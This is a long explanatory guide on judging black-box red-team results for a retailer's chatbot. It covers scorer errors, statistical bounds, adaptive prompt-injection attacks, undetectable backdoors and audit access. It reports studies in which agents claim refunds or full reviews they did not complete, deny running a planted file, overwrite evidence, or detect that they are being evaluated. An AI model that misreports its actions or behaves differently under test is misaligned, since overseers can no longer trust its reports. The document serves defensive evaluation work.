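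A planted string is often the best evidence available to an outsider. In the gift-message test with two accounts, if a made-up word such as "brindlewick" from the first account appeared in the second chat, it would almost certainly have leaked, provided the tester had never typed it there.

When an attack is meant to trigger an action, checking the system's state afterwards is better than judging its reply. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks that includes retail returns and exchanges. τ-bench scores each task by comparing the final database with the correct one, so nobody has to interpret the agent's wording. Checking only that the agent called a refund tool is weaker, since the payment system may have rejected the request.

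Both methods require a separate check for each goal. A language-model judge needs only a description of success, so it appeals to vendors who want one tool for every customer.

### When the assistant misreports what it did

Suppose the tester asks for a refund after the deadline. The assistant calls the refund tool and the payment system rejects the request as late, but the assistant writes, "I've refunded £8 to your card." A judge that reads only the chat would record a successful attack, although the retailer's control blocked the refund. *HINTBench* (2026) calls this a "state false report", in which the agent reports success after a tool returns a failure or an unclear outcome.

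This is common in customer service. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) analyses 9,876 simulated conversations from eight models, each scored by the final state of the system. Agents failed 895 of the retail tasks. They presented 47% of those failures as successes, admitted 28%, and were ambiguous about the rest. In telecom tasks, the share of false successes was only 3%, so the retailer can't assume a rate from another business applies to its own assistant. The simulated customers were making ordinary requests, so attacks might produce a different rate.

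Other agents also misreport their work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review collections of files and compared their final reports with records of what they had opened. The agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 80% of those incomplete runs, they either claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap. Nobody had attacked the agents or told them to hide anything. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures described by users, found that the agent misreported its own actions in 10.3% of them. This is a share of complaints, so it doesn't show how often agents do this in ordinary use.

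Agents can also fail to report something they did. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), agents ran a planted file in 62 trials but mentioned the security problem in only 13 final reports. One agent denied that the file had ever run, although the logs recorded 19 executions. The planted file left a marker when it ran, but the marker was unreliable too, because some agents deleted or overwrote it, and one agent that had never run the file saved its own report in the same place. The researchers needed independent logs of the file system to tell these cases apart.

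For the refund tool, the possible errors are:

| | Money reached the card | No money moved |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant says it made a refund | Real success, visible in the chat | False alarm |
| Assistant doesn't mention a refund | Real success, missed by a chat scorer | No success |

The mug refund belongs in the bottom left. The retailer's payment records would show the refund sooner than the tester's bank statement, and would also show a refund to somebody else's card. So it makes sense to keep the attack black-box, as a thief would have to, but let the scorer read the records.

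### How often scorers are wrong

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) was the first hands-on comparison of open-source scanners, and it found large scoring errors. The researchers ran garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval against four models and labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand. In the worst case, garak's scorers had a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. PyRIT's language-model judges were the most reliable.

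Some of the mistakes were simple. A Giskard rule treated any reply containing the word "unethical" as safe, so it passed a reply in which the model said it was willing to produce unethical content. A garak rule missed a successful attack because it required a colon after a name. In a PyRIT test, the model gave both a refusal and the forbidden answer, and the judge counted the reply as a refusal.

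In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), from the same Fujitsu research group, used a newer version of garak. They collected about 23,000 exchanges with three models and scored each reply with both garak's default scorers and the language model Grok-4.1. The two disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of replies in six of them.

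The team used a third scorer, GPT-5.2, as the reference for those 22 categories. Against that reference, the default scorers were 72% accurate and Grok was 89%. For malware requests, the default was 21% accurate and Grok was 95%. But the default was better at detecting text that a model had memorised and repeated (88% against 79%), probably because a string search is well suited to matching known text. Using Grok for only 17 categories gave slightly higher overall accuracy than using it for all 22.

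These accuracy figures measure agreement with another language model, which could make the same mistakes as Grok. That model matched a person's judgments on 93% of 200 replies, though the person was the paper's first author. The garak project also measures how well its own scorers perform, and its *Detector Quality Metrics* explains how the project calculates confidence intervals for the results.

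The two most important measures of a scorer's errors are precision, the share of flagged attempts that succeeded, and recall, the share of successful attempts that the scorer flagged. Yang Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured both on 596 human-labelled replies. Gao then added harmless wording around the harmful text, such as a refusal sentence at the start, to see whether correct verdicts changed.

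| Scorer | Precision | Recall | Correct flags lost to at least one wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini as judge | 81% | 65% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 94% | 17% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-3B as judge | 89% | 6% | 100% |

With recall this low, a vendor using the smallest Qwen model would have missed 94% of the successes. However, the judges were small, and Gao didn't tune their instructions. The classifier also had an advantage because HarmBench's developers built this dataset to validate it. It was much less robust when Gao used its weights to calculate misleading additions, which reversed 21 of 30 correct verdicts. Two human annotators also disagreed on five of 80 altered replies, in two cases because the refusal sentence had misled one of them.

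The HarmBench classifier did far worse in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., 2026). When the researchers sent harmful requests directly to Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier correctly judged only 45% of the replies they examined. Across the study's four judges, accuracy was close to chance on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies.

The difference comes partly from which replies people labelled. Schwinn and colleagues used only replies that another automated judge had already flagged, which removed most of the obvious refusals. Their result therefore shows that judges often misjudge borderline replies, which can determine the success rate. It doesn't show that a judge gets half of all replies wrong in an ordinary scan. Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, because sometimes nearly all of them agreed on the wrong answer.

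An attacker can also target the judge. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found weaknesses even in a commercial judging platform from Alibaba. A judge could also be misled without being attacked, for example if the retailer's assistant writes "I'm sorry, I can't do that" just before giving away an address.

### Correcting the count

Even a fairly accurate judge can badly miscount successes when they are rare. Suppose a vendor makes 1,000 attempts against the retailer's assistant and 2% truly succeed. The judge catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 5% of the failures as successes.

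| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Real failures | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The judge flags 67 attempts, but only 18 are real successes, so its precision is 27%. The vendor would report a success rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate.

To correct this, let $\pi$ be the true success rate, $s$ the share of successes that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly flags. The overall share it flags, $r$, is

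$$r=s\pi+f(1-\pi)$$

Rearranging gives

$$\pi=\frac{r-f}{s-f}=\frac{0.067-0.05}{0.90-0.05}=0.02$$

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the estimator assumes the judge does better than random guessing, so that $s$ is larger than $f$.

For classifiers that flag too much, Gao suggests a simpler correction: multiply the reported rate by precision. In this example, that gives 1.8%, because it leaves out the two successes the judge missed. Using precision from another dataset can cause a larger error. If half the attempts in the calibration set were successes, the same judge would have a precision of 95%, and the corrected rate would be 6.3%.

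The Rogan–Gladen formula relies on estimates of $s$ and $f$ from human-labelled examples, and these estimates can be imprecise. Suppose the vendor labels 200 failures and finds that the judge flagged ten. The estimate of $f$ is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2% to 8%. At 2%, the corrected success rate would be 5.3%, and at 8% it would be negative, which the vendor would have to report as zero. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore gives a confidence interval along with the corrected estimate.

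*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when $s$ and $f$ are close. Reusing the estimates for another model assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on both, so the vendor may need new labels when the retailer changes its model.

With only 67 flags, a person should read them all. This would remove the 49 false alarms but wouldn't find the two missed successes. A random check of 100 unflagged attempts would have about an 80% chance of missing both. For refunds, searching the payment records is easier and more reliable than reading the flags or sampling unflagged attempts.

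### Why success rates from different tools rarely compare

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and each must measure its quantity accurately. Many published comparisons fail at least one.

The attack success rate depends on whether it is calculated per attempt or per goal. Suppose the vendor's 1,000 attempts were 50 tries at each of 20 goals. The 20 successes are 2% of attempts. The success rate by goal is 100% if every goal had one success, but 5% if all the successes were for one goal. The vendor could honestly report any of these figures as the "attack success rate".

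Success rates are hard to compare when attacks get different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another, GCG, scored 31%. The first method had 392 tries at each goal and needed only one success, while GCG had one scored reply per goal. An attack with a 1% chance per try would succeed at least once in 392 independent tries 98% of the time, so the comparison doesn't show which method was better. In their own experiment, they sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to a Llama 2 model 50 times each and succeeded on 83% of goals. The best jailbreak in another study had scored 88% on that model with a similar number of tries, though the two studies used different judges.

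A test can produce an alarming success rate because its goals are easy or harmless. One set of supposedly forbidden requests included asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of its ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy. For the retailer, a suite full of requests for jokes about rival shops will produce a higher success rate than a suite about refunds, but that rate will be much less useful.

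**Sampling settings.** Chouldechova and colleagues also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the Llama 2 models chose their words. The success rate for a single try stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made some requests less likely to succeed and gave a small chance to others that had almost none. A laboratory result at one temperature may therefore not apply to the retailer's assistant if it uses a different one.

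Two equally secure assistants can have different reported attack success rates if the judge scoring their replies makes different mistakes on each. Suppose half the attacks on each assistant succeed, and the judge scores 80% of each assistant's replies correctly. On the first assistant, it catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of failed attacks as successes, so the reported rate is 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly counts 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and attack method.

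garak offers a partial solution by comparing each result with those of a reference group of models. The score is specific to a probe and scorer, so it takes account of how hard that combination is. However, as garak's documentation acknowledges, changing the reference group too often makes runs harder to compare. A relative score also can't tell the retailer whether its refund rules are adequate, because the reference models don't have its refund tool.

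The retailer can still usefully compare results from before and after a repair if it keeps the goals, number of tries, settings and scorer the same. Comparing two vendors' headline percentages is much less informative, even if both used garak.

### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

If each try has the same chance $p$ of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

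$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The term $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that every try fails. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. An attack that looks negligible in a single test could therefore be a serious problem if the retailer lets customers try as often as they like.

Putting an average success rate into the formula exaggerates the effect of repeated attempts whenever the chance of success differs between goals. If attacks on one of 100 goals always succeed and attacks on the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1%. After 100 attempts at each goal, the attacker has still achieved only 1% of the goals, but the formula gives 63%.

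*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes an experiment on an agent running a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Five injection tasks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt and 80% with 25 attempts. If every task had had an independent 57% chance on each attempt, the second figure would have been almost 100%.

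Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a way to allow for these differences. They make $n$ tries at each goal and fit a curve, called a Beta distribution, to the goals' chances of success. If $R_n$ is the share of goals that succeeded at least once in $n$ tries, the estimate for a larger number $N$ is

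$$R_N\approx 1-(1-R_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

When many goals have almost no chance of success, the fitted number $\alpha$ is small and extra tries help less. For example, if 40% of goals succeed within 100 tries and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the estimate for 1,000 tries is 76%. It would be 99% if every goal had the same chance of success. In the team's tests, predictions for 1,000 tries based on 100 were wrong by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

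The best attack can also depend on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that makes small random changes to each request did worse than the ADV-LLM method on the first try but better by the fifteenth. A vendor that ranks attacks after one try may therefore choose the wrong ones for imitating a persistent attacker.

Attempts can also depend on each other in other ways. Once the retailer blocks an account, further attempts from it are useless. A guardrail that bans a phrase will reject it every time, and an early refusal may make later refusals in the same conversation more likely. Attackers can also learn from failures and improve the next attempt, in which case the formula underestimates their chances.

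Scoring errors also add up over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly marks 5% of failed attacks as successes and its mistakes are independent, it has a 92% chance of flagging at least one of 50 harmless replies. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, an attack that made many tries ranked as the most successful before they corrected for the judge's precision and the least successful afterward. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

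## What a clean black-box result shows

Suppose a vendor sends 300 probes to the retailer's assistant and the scorer flags none of them. The vendor concludes that the assistant is secure. A clean run is real evidence, but that conclusion needs six further premises:

1. The scorer would have noticed a successful attack.
2. The vendor made enough attempts.
3. Real attackers will do no better than the vendor.
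4. The model has no hidden behaviour that the probes failed to set off.
5. The probes reached every part of the system that could do harm.
6. The assistant that customers use next month is the one the vendor tested.

Medical researchers face the same problem when a drug trial records no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding that the drug is harmless, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. A poor scorer is like a doctor who never asks about side effects. The other five premises can be false even if the scorer is perfect.

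### How much 300 failures rule out

As with repeated tries at one goal, the chance that $n$ independent attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is each attempt's chance of success. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05$$

Taking logarithms of both sides gives $n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05$, which is about $-3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

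$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 failed attempts, the success rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence. The exact formula, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives for small medical trials, is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, or 0.99% for $n = 300$. "95% confidence" means if the true rate were above 1%, a clean run of 300 would happen less than 5% of the time.

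| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of a clean run if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 74% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 5% |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this reasoning to eight test suites. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure from a model that fails on 1% of prompts. The largest has 2,100, fewer than the roughly 3,000 needed for the same chance if the model fails on 0.1%.

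The vendor's 300 probes may also provide much less evidence than 300 independent attempts. If they are 15 requests in 20 wordings each, and all the wordings of a request succeed or fail together, the vendor has made only 15 independent attempts, and the upper limit is 18%.

The limit also applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests. If the vendor picked probes at random from a list of English chat messages, the limit applies to other messages from that list, but not to order notes or messages in Welsh.

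The vendor can fairly reply that 1% is an upper limit and the true rate may be zero. That limit might also be good enough for refunds capped at £10, especially if the retailer blocks accounts after a few strange requests. It would be much harder to accept for customers' addresses, because 10,000 attempts at that rate would expose about 100 of them.

### Leaks that a sample misses

An experiment with planted secrets shows how often a sample of this size misses a real weakness. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, trained Qwen models to memorise invented 16-character secrets and then to refuse to reveal them. They combined eight roles, eight requests, eight output formats and eight kinds of pressure into 4,096 prompts. They ran every prompt on each of 48 model-secret pairs, so they knew exactly which prompts leaked.

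In 30 of the 48 cases, at least one prompt revealed the secret. A tester who chose 256 of the 4,096 prompts at random would miss every leak in about 41% of those 30 cases. Most of the misses would come from 13 cases in which seven or fewer prompts leaked. If only one prompt leaks, the tester has to try 3,892 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

One method improved on random choice by favouring prompts that resembled earlier successes. With 256 prompts, it found about 28% of the leaking prompts, compared with 6% for random choice, but it still missed every leak in about 43% of cases. It had no successes to compare prompts with until it found its first leak, so it mainly helped where the tester already knew there was one.

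A tester who sees only the results has to try all 4,096 prompts to be certain that none leaks. A real chat box accepts far more inputs than anyone could try. An auditor with a complete description of the system can easily check a leak that someone has already found. But Feng and Stiller prove that, even for this auditor, certifying the absence of leaks is in general "co-NP-complete", so no known method is fast in every case.

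Some systems are easier to certify because of how they work. Feng and Stiller identify a restricted type of model that can be certified quickly, though such models are much simpler than a commercial chatbot. A trusted filter is more useful to the retailer. If it replaces every reply that contains the secret with a safe one, the secret can't get out in any form the filter recognises, whatever the customer types.

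### Forecasting failures from near misses

A failed probe contains more information than the rule of three uses, because many probes that fail once would occasionally succeed if repeated. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls a probe's chance of success its elicitation probability. It uses the highest of these probabilities in a small test to predict the results of a much larger number of probes.

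Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one probe in $n$ reaches. For large $n$, they expect it to follow approximately

$$-\ln Q(n)= c\,n^{-k}$$

where $c$ and $k$ are constants fitted to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose the best one in 100 of a vendor's probes works 1% of the time, and the best one in 1,000 works 3% of the time. The left side has fallen from 4.61 to 3.51, or by 24%. Under the formula, it falls by another 24% with each tenfold increase in probes. The best of 10,000 should therefore work about 7% of the time, and the best of 100,000 about 13%.

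The team tested this on Claude models with requests for information about dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual result 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, forecasts of the worst query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Forecasts that are too low are dangerous because they make a system look safer than it is.

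A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it may be enough to distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one. The practical obstacle is the number of replies a black-box test would need. Most of the experiments used the model's internal word probabilities, which a visitor to the retailer's chat can't see. When the team measured success by repeated sampling instead, they took at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries. The forecasts also assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt.

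### Attackers who adapt

Attackers adapt to defences, so *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of them, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The defences included special instructions to the model, extra training on known attacks, filters, and checks that rely on information hidden from the attacker.

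For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to beat it. Some methods used trial and error to train an attacker model, and others used a language model to repeatedly revise the most promising attacks. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. They checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out any that only exploited flaws in the scorer.

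Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. One defence that trained the model to resist injection let through 2% of a standard set of attacks but 96% of the adaptive ones. The most resistant of the four filters failed 71% of the time. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected subset of scenarios, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

These attackers had advantages that a thief might lack. The team allowed them large amounts of computing power to test whether the defences could fail, rather than how much an attack would cost. The automated attacks on filters also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which the retailer's chat wouldn't reveal. But the human participants also succeeded, with limited information and feedback. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that filters are still useful against unsophisticated attackers.

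Other comparisons find a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), with a small Qwen model, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. With a Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. *PIArena* (2026) reports that defences that work on one set of tests often fail on another, so even a large fixed test suite can give a misleadingly good result.

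Models have improved since Nasr and colleagues' experiments. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks collected from a public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The Google DeepMind team then built a stronger attacker, in which eight pairs of AI agents worked on the same injection, shared notes and saw one another's best attempts. The agents tried to make the target call a tool unrelated to the user's request.

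The table shows the share of 100 scenarios in which the target resisted every attempt.

| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 7% | 5% | 1% |

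A vendor that attacked Gemini 4 Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash could have made 15,000 attempts without a success, and the rule of three would have given an upper limit of 0.02% on the success rate per attempt. Yet the same target failed in 34 of the 100 scenarios against a stronger attacker that made about twice as many attempts at each. The 0.02% limit would have applied only to the weaker attacker's attempts, but the retailer could easily have mistaken it for a measure of the target's security.

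Kurakin and colleagues had turned off Google's defences outside the model, so a finished product might resist the attacks better. Their attacks also requested harmless actions, which a model has less reason to refuse than an obvious theft. But the retailer's assistant issues refunds every day, so it may not treat a request for one as suspicious.

A failed adaptive attack doesn't prove much either. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a way of training agents to resist injection, describes using an existing search tool to attack the defended models. In most configurations every attempt scored zero, so the search had nothing to improve on. *RAISED* does not count these runs as a success for the defence, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". A vendor should likewise report whether its adaptive attack ever made progress, and preferably show that it works on an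 undefended assistant.

### Defences that don't depend on the model's judgment

The best reply to this evidence is that a retailer doesn't have to rely on the model for protection. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine defensive setups by an attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. The only setup that didn't leak used ordinary application code to check each reply before the user saw it, and it was tested against 15,000 attacks.

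The rule of three would give the same upper limit, 0.02%, as for the weak attacker in the Gemini example. The output check deserves more trust because it uses code rather than a model to find and block a known secret, so an attacker can't persuade it to let the secret through. It could still miss a translated or encoded secret, but the retailer can examine that specific weakness.

Other defences use fixed rules to control what an agent may do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing two of them, Progent and CaMeL, against an attacker who knows the rules and can adapt. If almost no attacks succeed, that would be evidence that these defences are meaningfully stronger than earlier ones. If the defences fail, researchers will have repeated the mistake of trusting results from weak attacks.

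The retailer can apply the same idea to refunds. If the payment system rejects any refund above £10, however the request is worded, an order note can't get around the limit. The engineers still have to check that the limit covers every route to a payment, and that a thief can't get 50 refunds that each fall under it. These are ordinary software questions, which the engineers can answer better by reading the code than by sending another thousand chat messages.

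### Triggers that tests cannot find

Everything so far assumes that the model's makers were honest. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a malicious trainer who gives a customer a model with a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes its output when the input contains a secret signal.

Their first theorem assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography relies on them. Under that assumption, for any training procedure, a malicious trainer can produce a model with a backdoor that no efficient black-box tester can detect. "Efficient" means the tester's computing time grows at a manageable rate. The backdoor is also "non-replicable", so seeing inputs that trigger it doesn't help someone who lacks the key make new ones.

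The construction uses digital signatures. A person with a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. The trainer builds a signature check into the model alongside its normal computation. Suppose a malicious company trained the retailer's classifier for photographs of returned goods. Someone with the secret key could alter a photograph of an undamaged mug very slightly so that it carried a valid signature, and the classifier would label the mug "damaged". The retailer could test ordinary photographs for years without finding a valid signature by chance.

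The theorem doesn't imply that any particular model has a backdoor, or that trainers commonly plant them. It concerns classifiers, so it doesn't automatically apply to a chatbot that writes text. Someone who can inspect the weights might still detect the backdoor, because this construction doesn't hide the signature check from them. A second theorem covers people with that access, under a different cryptographic assumption, but only for a simple kind of network called random Fourier features.

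A customer may also be able to stop a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss adding random noise to each input, which can disrupt a small hidden signal. This fails if the trainer makes the signal strong enough to survive the noise. The customer could instead require proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure, including how it chose its random numbers.

A trainer who controls the whole process has more power than an outsider who only adds false examples to the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a backdoor installed only through the labels on training examples can't have the same protection. If the model could learn the trigger from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it in the same way. This result is encouraging for model suppliers but helps the retailer's tester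 little, because the proof assumes that the defender can inspect the model and already has examples of the trigger.

### Information limits without a malicious trainer

A failure can be too rare in the tests for the tester to notice, even if nobody planted it. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers two models that behave identically except on certain "trigger" inputs, where one is safe and the other isn't. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of test inputs that are triggers, and $\delta$ the share in real use. If a tester draws $m$ inputs at random from the test set, then for at least one of the two models, the expected error in the estimate of real-world risk is at least

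$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

where $L$ is the difference in average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, between trigger inputs and other inputs.

Suppose the retailer's assistant ignores its refund rules whenever a customer writes in Welsh. One test message in 10,000 is in Welsh, so a tester who sends 300 messages has a 3% chance of including one. The retailer then opens a branch in Wales, where 10% of messages are in Welsh. If $L$ is 1, the formula gives an expected error of at least 2.4 percentage points. Better statistics wouldn't help, because both models would usually give the tester identical answers.

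By the rule of three again, the tester needs about $3/\varepsilon$ inputs for a 95% chance of hitting a trigger. That is 30,000 messages in this example, although a person who thought of testing Welsh would need only one.

Adaptive testers aren't restricted to random inputs, so Srivastava proves a separate limit for them:

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon)$$

This result is much weaker when triggers are rare, because it depends on $\varepsilon$ rather than $\delta$. To show that an adaptive tester could miss a trigger that is common in real use, Srivastava has to assume that someone uses cryptography to hide it. The results describe worst cases, and Srivastava states that they don't imply typical models behave this way.

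*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) gives some idea of how hard such behaviour is to find in real models. It describes models trained to favour a particular person or organisation under certain conditions. Five fixed auditing techniques detected none of them at the first three levels of auditor knowledge, although auditors at the third level knew the conditions that set off the behaviour. At the highest level, an automated auditor set it off in 40% to 70% of conversations. But the smallest untrained model also gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time, so even these results were not clear evidence of a trained loyalty.

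The retailer can reasonably reply that its supplier has little reason to plant a backdoor just to steal mugs. Spending most of a limited budget looking for one would be a poor use of the money. A supplier with a good reputation, a contract and its own internal tests gives the retailer better protection than another few hundred probes. But the retailer's confidence should then rest on those safeguards, and the report shouldn't present it as a result of the black-box test.

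### What the chat window doesn't reach

A more ordinary problem is that some failures leave no trace in the assistant's answers.

| Part | Failure that a clean chat test could miss | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Someone planted examples that affect only one unusual phrase | The model supplier |
| Supply chain | A software component sends copies of conversations to an outsider | The retailer's engineers and their suppliers |
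| Logs | A contractor can read every customer's address | The retailer |
| Other customers' data | Accounts opened before 2020 lack a permission check | The retailer's engineers |

Even a careful outside tester would miss the problem in the last example. The two-account test with the gift message uses new accounts, and both would pass. Testing real customers' accounts without their permission would be wrong and probably illegal. An engineer could find the missing check by searching the database for accounts without it.

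A clean result shows that the chat resisted the attacks in the test, which is a much narrower claim than that the system is secure. A vendor can reasonably defend the test's scope by pointing out that it never promised to examine anything else and that other specialists do, but this doesn't justify the broader claim.

### How much access should a tester have?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access. With white-box access, an auditor can compute stronger attacks, study what happens inside the model, and fine-tune it to find abilities that its safety training hides. The paper also argues for access to information about the model, such as its training data, documentation and internal test results, which helps an auditor decide what to look for. For instance, an auditor who knew that few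 of the training examples were in Welsh would know to test Welsh.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Documents can describe what a company intended, but querying the system provides evidence of what it does. Auditors can easily repeat the queries and use the same method on different models. Black-box access also carries fewer risks than deeper access, which could expose a supplier's secrets or customers' data.

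For the retailer, the case for outside testing is stronger. A researcher who studies only the model's weights may learn a lot about the model but nothing about the refund tool, while someone using the web chat encounters the guardrails, retrieval and tools together, as a thief would. Outside testers are also less likely to share the engineers' assumptions about what customers will type, and they can start without weeks of negotiation over confidential material. They are less independent, though, if the retailer chooses the goals, pays for the work and decides whether to publish the report.

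These positions are compatible because a minimum can be necessary without being sufficient. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* goes too far in also claiming that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. They may not match if customers use the system differently from the testers, or if the operator gives auditors a different version.

The retailer probably can't give a tester the weights, since it rents the model. But it can easily provide the system prompt, the list of tools and a search of its payment records. It makes sense to have one person attack the assistant without this information and another use it to look for what the first missed. If the second person quickly finds a serious flaw, the retailer also learns that the first test's clean result was weak evidence of security.

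### When the system changes

The assistant may soon change. A model supplier can update its model without telling the retailer, and a harmless assistant can become dangerous when an engineer adds a tool for changing delivery addresses. Checks such as *KBF* (2026), which compares answers to harmless factual questions with those of a reference model, can reveal some model changes, but they won't reveal a new tool.

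Results can change even without an update. Feng and Stiller ran their 4,096 prompts both in groups and one at a time. For one secret, a single prompt caused a leak when the prompts were run in groups, but none did when they were run individually. The same model would have failed or passed the complete check depending on how the server processed the prompts. Repeating the individual check gave identical results, so a tester could have rerun it without noticing the problem.

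Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in November 2026, reported more signs that the model had detected it was being evaluated.

Model-agnostic tools work well for ordinary updates because the retailer can run the same suite after each one. A small daily test could catch a sudden change, while the full suite runs whenever someone changes the model, the system prompt or a tool. This works only if the engineers tell the testers about changes that aren't visible in the chat.

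### A model statement of results

A clean report on the retailer's assistant could fit on one page. All the details in this example are invented.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Dates | 23 to 27 November 2026 |
| Target | The support assistant on the retailer's test site, with the refund tool on and refunds limited to a penny |
| Version | System prompt 14, with order-lookup and refund tools. The retailer recorded the model's version and saw no change during the week |
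| Access | Web chat and order notes through four test accounts, without the code, weights or system prompt |
| Scoring | The retailer searched its payment records for refunds, and the testers searched replies for invented details from other test accounts |
| Scorer check | The scorers found all ten successes that the testers had staged beforehand |
| Fixed probes | The testers drew each probe at random from a documented list of English messages and sent it in a new session |
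| Adaptive attacks | Twenty searches of up to 150 messages each found nothing. The same attacker succeeded against an assistant without guardrails |
| Not tested | Training data, supply chain, logs, older customer accounts, the web application, images and messages in other languages |
| Repeat when | The model, system prompt, tools or guardrails change, or after three months |

The fixed probes produced these results:

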